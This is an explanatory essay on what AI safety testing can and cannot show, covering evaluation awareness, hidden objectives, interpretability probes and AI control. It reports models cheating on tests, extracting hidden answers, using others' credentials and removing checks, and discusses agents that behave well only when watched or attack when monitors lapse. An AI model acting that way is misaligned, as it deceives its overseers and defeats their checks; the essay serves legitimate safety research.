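A model may fail a capability test because testers have not found the right way to use it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might still succeed with more training, better tools or different instructions.

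Their best example is a test of whether models could exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, initially exploited only 5 per cent of them. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a new *scaffold*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. With the new scaffold, the model exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them given several attempts.

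How much this matters depends on who might use the hidden ability. To rule out misuse, testers have to be better than the attackers at drawing out what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle but very hard in practice, especially against a well-funded state. To rule out harm by a misaligned model acting alone, testers have to find everything the model could do for itself. Barnett and Thiergart know of no method for showing that testers have done this.

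Barnett and Thiergart are right that no series of failures proves that a model can't do something, but the same is true of any claim that rests on observation. A reviewer can still ask how often a capable model would have failed the test. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that an incapable model always fails. If half of all capable models would also fail because the testers made little effort, a failure is only twice as likely from an incapable model as from a capable one, a likelihood ratio of 2. If thorough elicitation would cut that share to 5 per cent, the ratio is 20.

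The GPT-4 Turbo example also weakens inability claims less than it may seem to, because a score of 5 per cent already showed that the model could exploit some of the flaws. It would have been a mistake to treat that low success rate as a stable limit. Reviewers have better evidence of inability when a model fails every task, including the easier steps with hints.

A claim that a model can't do something is strongest when the testers had advantages that no likely user will have. They might use a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and train it further on examples of the task. Training on examples may also reveal abilities that the model has been holding back. Barnett and Thiergart object that testers have no examples of skills that no human has. This is a serious problem for a claim about superhuman hacking, but much less so for a claim that a model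 can't carry out a known kind of attack. Either claim should lapse when better tools appear.

Tests can also rule out more risk when a model's measured ability is far below the dangerous level. METR relied on such a margin when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It measured the model's *50 per cent time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessor with respect to automating AI research or copying itself beyond human control. Even the top of the range is far shorter than a research project that takes people months.

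### Proxy tasks and partial progress

Testers usually replace a dangerous task with safe proxy tasks. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that failure on a proxy is reassuring only if the dangerous task requires the skill it tests. A model that can't guess passwords could still steal data if someone has left the password in a file. Testers with enough expertise may be able to list the routes a human criminal would take. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can do this for an AI system acting alone, which might find a route that no human would consider.

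Even with good proxies, evaluators can easily overestimate what a set of failures shows. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues introduced a method that splits a dangerous task into steps and starts the model at the beginning of each. For the coding agent, the steps might be finding a password, reaching the customer database, getting the data past the firewall and hiding the evidence. Suppose the agent fails all ten tests at each of the four steps.

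*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many attempts at individual steps such a record can cover in real use while keeping the chance that the agent completes the whole task to 1 in 100 or less, at 97.5 per cent confidence. The record covers 169 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

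The difference comes from whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Ten failures per step cannot rule out a success rate of about 9 per cent at every step. At that rate, the chance of four successes in a row is only about 1 in 17,000. But an agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, and its chance of getting them within eleven attempts is already slightly above 1 in 100.

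A coding agent that saves files and notes between tasks could keep much of its progress. Both figures also assume that an agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say the tests do not check this assumption.

### METR's three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

Measurement gets even harder when a model is near the limit of the available tests. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three very different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same test runs, differing only in how it scored cheating. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold.

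| How METR treats cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide partly because METR had no data for several of its long tasks after it discarded the cheating attempts. Long tasks are the most informative for a model this capable. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

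METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but unlike METR's conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it does not rest on a clear margin in METR's own measurements. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

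The right way to score cheating depends on the claim. Extracting a hidden answer shows that a model can find and exploit a flaw, but not that it can do 270 hours' worth of legitimate work. If the coding company's agent breaks a task's rules to get a better result, the company should record an unauthorised action whether or not the code works.

### Failures that nobody anticipated

Tests designed around known dangers can miss dangers nobody has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that human experts have missed. Testers would not know to test for those threats.

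Random samples of real tasks are better in this respect because the company doesn't need a complete list of failures in advance. The 3/n bound covers every kind of serious action, including kinds nobody predicted, as long as the checker recognises them when they happen.

Once testers have found some failures, they may want to know how likely a new kind is. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a method for limiting this risk. After each task, testers update an upper limit on the total probability of failures they have not yet seen, and they stop when the limit falls below a chosen threshold. Unlike the ordinary 3/n bound, this limit remains valid even though testers use the results to decide when to stop.

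The method assumes that the test tasks are independent draws from the same source as the real ones. It therefore works well for a coding company with an archive of ordinary jobs. It helps much less with an attack that someone invents after release, because the archive contains no such attack.

### Testing until a model passes

A test record without failures is weaker evidence of safety when a developer has tried many models and kept the one that passed. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and gives each version 30,000 tests. Each version has about a 5 per cent chance of passing without a failure, so if the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent. The developer could then release that version, although it is no better than the other 19.

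If the developer reports how many versions it tried, the calculation can be corrected for that number. With 20 versions, the developer would need about 60,000 clean tests on the chosen one to support the same bound at the same confidence. Alternatively, it could test the chosen version on 30,000 new tasks and report only those results. If that version fails and the developer tries another, the same problem arises again.

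If a developer trains a model on the test cases, the model can learn to behave well on those cases and remain unreliable elsewhere. The cases are then no longer a fair sample of its behaviour, however many times the developer repeats them. Littlewood and Strigini noted a similar problem with ordinary software, where a repair can introduce a new fault and only a long period without failures shows that it didn't. A developer should fix the failures its tests find, but it also needs new tests that played no part in the fix.

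If a model has a hidden objective, training it until it passes a test can make the pass nearly worthless as evidence of safety. The training might remove the objective or teach the model not to show it. The model passes in both cases, so the pass has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved visibly, because if OpenAI and METR could see the model cheat and conceal its misbehaviour, they would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR credited OpenAI for not training against the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, since such training could teach it to hide its intentions. A later model with much less visible misbehaviour might worry METR more, unless the evaluators had enough access to OpenAI's internal systems to rule out that it had learned to evade the monitors.

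### What tests support well

Many of these problems contribute to what Bengio and colleagues describe as an evaluation gap between how models perform in tests and how they behave after release. They report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. They also note that companies' safety frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically set no explicit numerical risk limits. Without such a limit, nobody can work out how many clean tests would be enough.

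Tests are much better at showing that a system is dangerous than that it is safe. If the coding agent met its limit, the chance of seeing any serious actions in 30,000 tests would be only 0.3 per cent. A single one would therefore be strong evidence against the company's claim, while 30,000 clean tests would be weak evidence for it. Inconclusive tests can also be useful. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards.

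Tests also support claims about fairly common behaviour under known conditions. If a model answers 60 per cent of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly, Barnett and Thiergart accept that it will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set. The coding company can use a few thousand realistic tasks to find out whether a new version of its agent breaks rules less often than the old one, if violations are frequent enough to measure.

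Claims about future models are weaker. Developers look for *precursor capabilities*, simpler abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop or add safeguards when they find them. Barnett and Thiergart argue that both kinds of ability might appear together, or so close together that the developer misses the warning. They want regulators to make developers publish and justify such assumptions, and to halt development if outside experts find the justifications inadequate. A halt is a drastic penalty for an inadequate justification, but publishing the assumptions would take little effort and help a customer judge what the test results mean.

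The coding company can realistically run 30,000 well-chosen tests. If none of them finds a failure and they closely resemble real work, it can claim a failure rate of no more than 1 in 10,000. The company's limit is 1,000 times lower, so it needs some other reason to believe that serious actions will be that rare.

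## Tests on a model that may know it is being tested

The calculations for the coding agent assumed that it behaves the same way in tests and in real use. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell the two apart, can make that assumption false. The problem is older than language models. *The Human Substitution Test as a Terminal Diagnosis for AI Evaluations* gives the example of Volkswagen, which programmed its cars to detect emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. The cars passed but exceeded the legal limits in normal driving, and repeating the same test on more cars would not have revealed this.

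### Two agents with the same record

Suppose two coding agents have each completed 30,000 tests without an unauthorised action. One has no hidden objective. The other would copy customer records to an outside server if it were sure that nobody would notice, but it behaves well in anything that might be a test. Their test results are identical, so a company with one of these agents can't use the results to tell which one it has.

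A clean record is equally probable in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is 1. A reviewer who put the chance of a hidden objective at 10 per cent before the tests should still put it at 10 per cent after 30 million of them. The tests are still useful for other purposes, such as finding careless mistakes.

The second agent doesn't have to recognise every test, because it could treat every task as a possible test and misbehave only when it had strong evidence that the situation was real. But it would then miss many real opportunities to misbehave, so an agent that is bad at telling tests from real use would probably either do less harm or give itself away.

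In most real cases, the agent probably recognises some tests but not all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of the company's tests tempt the agent to misbehave. If the agent has a hidden objective, each test has a 1 per cent chance of revealing that objective when the agent doesn't recognise the test, and no chance when it does. An agent without a hidden objective always passes.

If the agent fails to recognise u of the tests, a hidden objective goes undetected in every test with probability 0.99ᵘ. If the probability of a hidden objective was 10 per cent before testing, then after a clean record it is 0.1 × 0.99ᵘ / (0.1 × 0.99ᵘ + 0.9).

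| Share of tests recognised | Chance that an agent with a hidden objective passes all 1,000 | Likelihood ratio of a clean record | Probability of a hidden objective afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | 23,000 | 0.0005% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 152 | 0.07% |
| 90% | 37% | 2.7 | 3.9% |
| 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 9.1% |
| All | 100% | 1 | 10% |

The tests remain strong evidence even if the agent recognises half of the 1,000, because the other 500 bring the probability of a hidden objective below 0.1 per cent. If it recognises 90 per cent, the tests are weak evidence, and at 99 per cent they are nearly worthless. Caution on the agent's part also weakens the evidence. If each unrecognised test had only a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the objective, the final probability would be 3.9 per cent even if the agent recognised no tests.

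A 3.9 per cent chance that the agent has a hidden objective is high for the coding company, whose limit is one serious unauthorised action per 10 million tasks. Suppose an agent with a hidden objective would take one such action per 100,000 real tasks, or 100 per 10 million. A 3.9 per cent chance of having such an agent would then contribute an expected 3.9 serious actions per 10 million tasks.

### One clue shared by every test

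The table also assumes that each unrecognised test is a separate chance to catch the agent. Tests often share features, such as an invented company or oddly formatted replies from a tool. An agent that has learned to spot one of these features can recognise every test that has it.

Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the agent knows the clue and recognises every test, and a 10 per cent chance that it recognises none. On average it still recognises 90 per cent of the tests, but an agent with a hidden objective now has about a 90 per cent chance of passing all 1,000. The final probability of a hidden objective is therefore 9.1 per cent instead of 3.9 per cent.

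Adding more tests that share a clue doesn't help, because the probability stays at 9.1 per cent even with 10,000 tests. With separate clues, it would fall to 0.0005 per cent. The company would learn more from a smaller set of tests that several teams had built separately from different material. Even then, the teams might leave some of the same clues, much as separately written programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs.

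Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised that it was taking BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and decrypted the test's stored answers. BrowseComp measures an ability to search, so this wasn't evidence of a hidden objective. But a model that can identify a test has evidence that it is being tested on every question in it.

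### How often models recognise tests

The simplest way to look for evaluation awareness is to read a model's chain of thought. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, did this with OpenAI in work published in September 2025. They examined a stage of training for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, in which reinforcement learning rewarded the model for completing difficult tasks. During this stage, the share of samples from alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent.

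In March 2026 OpenAI published a follow-up by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. It notes that this stage of training contained no alignment tests, so the model had not simply practised on them. The model also never said that it was in an alignment test during tests of ability, so it was not making the remark indiscriminately.

The researchers also edited the model's reasoning to see whether awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert misbehaviour increased when they removed remarks about being tested and decreased when they inserted such remarks, a clear but partial effect. Other models may react less. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which the same kind of edit had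 at most small effects on the answers of reasoning models that anyone can download.

A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Hobbhahn asks how far anyone can trust the other 80 per cent of samples when 20 per cent mention being tested. An OpenAI test that tempts a model to falsify a log shows how hard this is to answer. A late version of o3 from that stage of training took the misaligned action in 95.2 per cent of samples, and the released model did so in 0.7 per cent. Over the same period, reasoning about how someone might score or oversee the task fell from 54.9 per cent of samples to 2.7 per cent. OpenAI could not yet say whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about scoring and oversight.

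Forkast reports that in Apollo's later tests, a version of GPT-5.5 said it was in an alignment test in 43 per cent of samples, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16 per cent. The same doubt applies to this fall, since the newer model may have recognised fewer tests or mentioned them less often.

Another method is to ask the model directly. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, from LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, used 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models up to five questions about whether each record came from a test, and scored each record by the share of yes answers. They calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model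 from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

The models raised many false alarms, and an AUROC of 0.89 does not mean that a model recognises 89 per cent of tests. In a separate experiment on real coding sessions, six models called the session a test in about half their answers overall. Asking directly might make a model more suspicious, so Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. Treating them this way assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested and which is least likely to be true of a model with a hidden objective.

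Researchers can also look for awareness of a test in a model's internal computations. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.2 in its system card, the document it publishes about a new model's testing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says the card reports that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, the internal evidence linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. The card gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. cheema is right to complain about this, because a reviewer needs that information to correct the test results.

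OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra did. In June 2026, Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that measured behaviour more directly. It added one line to a task that tempts a model to cheat, saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 per cent to 7 per cent, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 per cent to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and this comparison used a single task, so peralice calls the findings very tentative. Still,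 they suggest that two models given the same information can differ greatly in how much they act on it.

None of these figures belongs in the first column of the table. If an agent recognised 43 per cent of the company's tests, and each remaining test gave a separate chance to catch it, a clean record would leave only about a 0.04 per cent chance of a hidden objective. The evidence could be much weaker because researchers may miss some recognition and tests may share the same clues. An agent with a hidden objective may also recognise tests more often than the models researchers have measured.

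*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

### What the law asks tests to prove

The identical-record argument is central to a position paper by Seth and Sankarapu (2026), *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability, or that its bias stays within a stated limit, but deny that they can establish the absence of a hidden objective or of deception. A claim of absence covers situations outside the test, where a model that hid its objective would behave differently.

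They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't repeat the check or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. A fragile claim may still be true.

People already make a similar distinction when they assess one another. *The Human Substitution Test* suggests imagining a strategic person in place of the AI and asking whether the evaluation would still work. An exam can show whether a translator knows French, but no serious employer would rely on a test of whether a new cashier will steal. Employers use safeguards instead, as the bank does in Shlegeris's comparison.

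Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 governance instruments, including laws, voluntary codes and one vetoed bill. They compared the access to a model that each instrument's accepted evidence depends on with the access outside evaluators can normally get, and they call the difference the "audit gap". The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human overseers to be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but it sets no standard for how accurate an interpretation must be and no method for checking it.

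Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, did best in Seth and Sankarapu's review because it mostly covers things that tests can measure. California's SB-53, which requires frontier developers to report how they assess catastrophic risk, did badly. Seth and Sankarapu think such a report is meaningful only if developers can show that a model lacks, for instance, the early signs of an ability to escape control.

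The review is less conclusive than the argument behind it. In its worked example for California, the law explicitly requires only a report and the disclosure of serious incidents, and the reviewers infer the need to prove that there are no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu also acknowledge that they checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts.

Their definition of the gap doesn't quite fit the California rating either. The law accepts developers' own tests and documents, which outside evaluators can often examine, so by that definition the gap should be small. The poor rating makes more sense as a judgement that the documents can't support the claim. If so, more access to the same kind of evidence wouldn't solve the problem.

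Defenders of testing reply that good evaluations, organised into a safety case, can give a probability of failure, as they do in aviation. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how aircraft fail and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet, but that frontier AI has no comparable limits.

"Cannot verify" is too strong if a model recognises only some of the tests. If it recognised half, the other half would still provide strong evidence. But defenders of the tests need a justified estimate of how many went unrecognised, even by a model that was trying to hide. Nobody has a reliable way to produce that estimate. Until someone does, behavioural tests cannot satisfy a legal requirement to show that a model has no hidden objective.

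Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if, over the next two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the models.

### More realistic tests

If awareness weakens the evidence, testers can make tests harder to recognise. The coding company is well placed to do this because it has an archive of real tasks, including their code and instructions. But it still has to simulate part of each task, since it can't let an agent under test change live software.

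A model can recognise a test from its simulated parts. OpenAI has warned that a model may notice inconsistent replies from simulated tools even when the rest of the conversation came from real use, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Newer models may also detect simulations that earlier models took to be real. *The Human Substitution Test* adds that useful work involves many details, such as the conversation history, connected tools and current events. Inventing all of them convincingly takes considerable resources, and a single mistake can reveal the test.

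Making the test scenario accurate may not be enough either, because models are sometimes wrong about the facts. Hobbhahn describes a test whose scenario involved a successor to OpenAI's o4-mini. The model being tested would not accept that anything called o4 or o5 existed, so Apollo had to change the scenario until the model treated it as plausible.

Developers can at least measure how recognisable their tests are. Li and colleagues recommend publishing an awareness score beside each safety result. This would help reviewers give less weight to the most obvious tests, but a low score would not prove that a model had failed to recognise a test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic, in its 2026 risk report, acknowledged that its measures of awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers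 believe.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to reduce its awareness of being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Hobbhahn describes a similar result from Anthropic. When the company suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model spoke less about being tested and misbehaved more. He cautions that the cause of the increase is not settled. Even so, a company that looked only at the unadjusted tests would have been too optimistic.

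### Evidence from real use

Records of real use avoid part of the problem, because there is no test for the model to recognise. In November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared model behaviour in tests and in real use. They tested whether six models respected warnings, then looked for similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

All six models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test than in real use. Infobae reports that they said they were in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones. Many misunderstood the test's purpose. The models succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts where they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8 per cent of those where they assumed it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the task.

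Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look less safe than it is. But the study gives little reassurance about hidden objectives, because a model that understood what the test was for succeeded more often than the overall rate of 46.1 per cent, and a capable model with something to hide would try to guess the test's purpose correctly. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they could only roughly match test cases to real ones, and that six models are a small sample.

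A more basic limit of evidence from real use is that a model with a hidden objective might wait for an opportunity that has not yet arisen. Until then, its record in real use would also match that of a model with no hidden objective. It might also mistake real tasks for tests and hold back. If it does act, the harm is real, so a company that learns from real use needs monitoring that can stop a dangerous action.

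In December 2026 OpenAI said that it combines fixed tests, observation during training and use, and audits by AI agents that search for failures. According to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, the company thinks the combination gives more convincing evidence than any one method alone. The audits found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task and removed checks that were in their way. Either could count as a serious unauthorised action under the coding company's claim. But these audits can't show how often such things happen in real use, because they search for failures instead of sampling ordinary tasks.

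### Looking inside the model

*Interpretability* research studies a model's internal computations as well as its answers. It could distinguish two agents with the same record if the hidden objective leaves an internal trace. One common tool is the *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from the numbers a model computes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7.

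Probes have done even better at detecting deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes distinguished honest from strategically deceptive answers with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. The probes detected 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the honest ones.

At that error rate, the coding company would still get about 10,000 false alarms a year if it ran such a probe once on each of its million annual tasks. If 100 of the tasks involved real deception, only about one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. A small team could read all the alarms, since they would average 27 or 28 a day. The bigger uncertainty is whether the probe would work as well on an objective that arose by accident in training as it did on the researchers' scenarios.

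In a 2025 blind audit by Marks and colleagues, one group of researchers gave a model a hidden objective, and several teams tried to discover it without being told what it was. Seth and Sankarapu report that the teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team that had no access to the training data. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the tools, because access to the data may also have helped.

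*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, has since made such exercises easier to repeat by providing a larger set of models. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as a secret political loyalty. The models did not reveal these behaviours when asked. The most effective tools for finding them used other AI models to generate varied prompts for the target, and so tested its behaviour from the outside. This is some evidence against Seth and Sankarapu's view that only internal evidence can fill the gap, although such prompts might fail on a model whose objective was better hidden.

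Sheshadri and colleagues also found that success depended heavily on how they had trained the behaviour into the model, and that stronger training against confession made the behaviour harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) questions whether tools that find these behaviours would also find objectives that arose naturally, because researchers implant the behaviours with narrow extra training.

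Suppose the agent may have recognised every test, so the reviewer still puts the chance of a hidden objective at 10 per cent, and an internal audit then finds nothing. If the audit would catch 80 per cent of hidden objectives and raise a false alarm on 10 per cent of models without one, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and the chance falls to 2.4 per cent. If it would catch only 30 per cent of objectives that arose naturally, the ratio is 1.3 and the chance is still about 8 per cent.

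OpenAI warns that training against a probe could spoil this evidence, just as training against the chain of thought could. Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose that developers support the same claim with three kinds of internal evidence: a probe, an experiment that changes parts of the model's internal activity to see whether its behaviour changes, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An outside evaluator would repeat each check in a secure computing environment and publish the result even if the check failed.

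The trial that Seth and Sankarapu propose is practical, but it covers only claims that an evaluator can check on a separate set of examples, such as "the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons". It therefore wouldn't settle whether a model has a hidden objective. They think that probes and smaller experiments could run securely today on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They think the full procedure is not yet feasible for models with more than 405 billion.

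Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators who look for deception need to see inside models, because models' awareness of being tested increasingly affects tests done from the outside. Most outside evaluators still work mainly with a model's inputs and outputs. The coding company can't run a probe if it only rents the model over the internet. It can ask the developer to say who examined the model's internals, what kinds of hidden objective the audit could have found, and how many implanted objectives the same auditors had found in blind exercises.

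## Limiting the harm a misaligned system could do

After behavioural tests and an internal audit, the coding company may still face a chance of several per cent that its agent has a hidden objective. AI control lets the company argue for safety without ruling this out. The company claims that, within a particular set of safeguards, the agent can't do unacceptable harm even if it has such an objective.

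Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (2024) sets out the argument in detail. A developer can try both to make sure that its model isn't scheming and to make sure that a scheming model couldn't get past the safeguards. A scheming model then causes a catastrophe only if both efforts fail. Redwood Research thought control deserved at least as much investment as alignment, the work of giving models the aims their developers intend.

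### The premises

A control argument has three premises: the safeguards cover every action that could cause the harm, the model isn't capable enough to beat them, and the people who tested them were at least as good at finding attacks as the model is.

The coding company could easily leave some of the agent's actions unmonitored. If a second model reads every code change but nobody checks the commands the agent runs, the agent can do damage through a command. Human review is too slow and expensive for a million tasks a year, and a misaligned agent might do all its harm in one action or within a few minutes. Redwood Research therefore proposes cheap automated monitoring that refers suspicious actions to people, along with limits on what the agent can see and do.

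The monitor must not be scheming too. Redwood Research knows only one way to rule that out with confidence, which is to use a model too weak to scheme. It gives GPT-4 as an example. A developer can then have an older, weaker model watch a newer one, provided the weaker model can still understand what the stronger one is doing.

The model might underperform on purpose to make its abilities look limited, so the red team trains it to carry out each attack.

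Redwood Research expected a red team to have several advantages over the first highly useful models. People on the red team can plan for weeks with AI help, and they know what the safeguards are. They can also retry after a failed attack, whereas a model whose attack fails may be caught.

### Testing the safeguards

In a control evaluation, the red team has the agent attack the real safeguards and counts how many attacks succeed, instead of waiting for the agent to misbehave on its own. This tests the whole system and measures capability more than intent. An agent that recognises the test can mislead the testers only by attacking badly, so evaluation awareness matters less here.

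This greatly reduces the number of tests needed. Suppose, as before, that an agent with a hidden objective would attempt one serious action per 100,000 tasks, or 100 in 10 million. To stay within the company's limit of one per 10 million, the safeguards have to stop 99 of every 100 attempts. By the 3/n rule, about 300 red-team attacks would support that claim if the safeguards stopped all of them. Waiting to see whether the agent misbehaves would take 30 million tests.

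The company doesn't know how often a misaligned agent would really try to cause serious harm, but it can make that frequency matter less by withdrawing the agent as soon as it catches one attempt. Redwood Research recommends counting a caught attempt as a success, because it reveals the misalignment and makes a shutdown much more likely. If the safeguards catch a share c of attempts, and every attempt they miss does serious harm, the expected number of seriously harmful actions before the first catch is at most (1 − c)/c, however often the agent tries.

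| Share of attempts caught | Expected serious actions before the first catch | Attacks needed, all caught, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 14 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 59 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 299 |

The company's six-month claim allows an expected 0.05 serious actions, so a catch rate of 95 per cent would be about enough.

These small numbers depend on strong assumptions. The red team's attacks have to be as good as the agent's best, and the safeguards have to be equally likely to catch every attempt. An agent that waited until the monitor was out of service would succeed far more often. The company also needs time to react. If 1,000 copies of the agent each made one attempt before anyone could stop them, about 10 would succeed even at a catch rate of 99 per cent.

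Redwood Research doesn't take such results at face value either. If a control evaluation put the chance of catastrophe from scheming models below 1 per cent, Redwood would estimate the actual chance at roughly 5 to 20 per cent, because the red team may have missed an attack or mismeasured the models' abilities. Those figures are for the chance of a catastrophe, not the chance that safeguards miss a single attempt. But if the coding company made an error of similar size, and its safeguards missed 20 per cent of attempts instead of 1 per cent, the expected number of serious actions before it first caught one would be 0.25, five times its six-month allowance.

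### The case for control

Control's main attraction is that developers can start now, with the models they have. Redwood Research argued that control needs no fundamental breakthrough, whereas no existing technique could show whether a model was scheming. Developers can also improve safeguards by trial and error. The red team finds a weakness, the developer fixes it, and the red team tries again. It should use new attacks each time, for the same reason that a retrained model needs new tests.

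Control also suits a customer such as the coding company, which controls the agent's permissions but not the model.

Redwood Research aims only to get useful work from the first AI systems that could greatly speed up safety research. It hopes that this research will reduce the risk from the more powerful systems that follow.

### Where control stops working

Redwood Research concedes that control will fail for sufficiently powerful models. People and weaker models oversee the strongest model, and if its abilities exceed theirs by too much, they can no longer tell what it is doing. The red team has the same problem, so the evaluation becomes unreliable at about the same time as the safeguards. Buck Shlegeris has said that control techniques probably reduce risk even for "moderately superintelligent" models, though he admits the term is vague.

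Wentworth (2025) raises a different objection in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, which is that control addresses the wrong failures. He considers 2 to 20 per cent a reasonable estimate of the chance that an early, roughly human-level system schemes successfully. But he expects most of the danger to come later, from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

In what he considers the typical path to disaster, a developer asks a human-level AI how to make a superintelligence safe. The AI produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Nobody can safely check the answer by building a superintelligence, so the developer believes it and goes ahead. Safeguards against scheming don't prevent this, because the AI never schemes.

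Shlegeris replied that this was a reasonable account of control's limitations, but it didn't convince him that control should get less than about 20 per cent of safety research effort. He thought it was clearly worthwhile to stop early systems from escaping or sabotaging research. He also counts getting useful research out of scheming models as part of control, though researchers had done less work on that. His definition excludes getting useful research out of models that aren't scheming, so it doesn't cover the problem of slop from an honest model.

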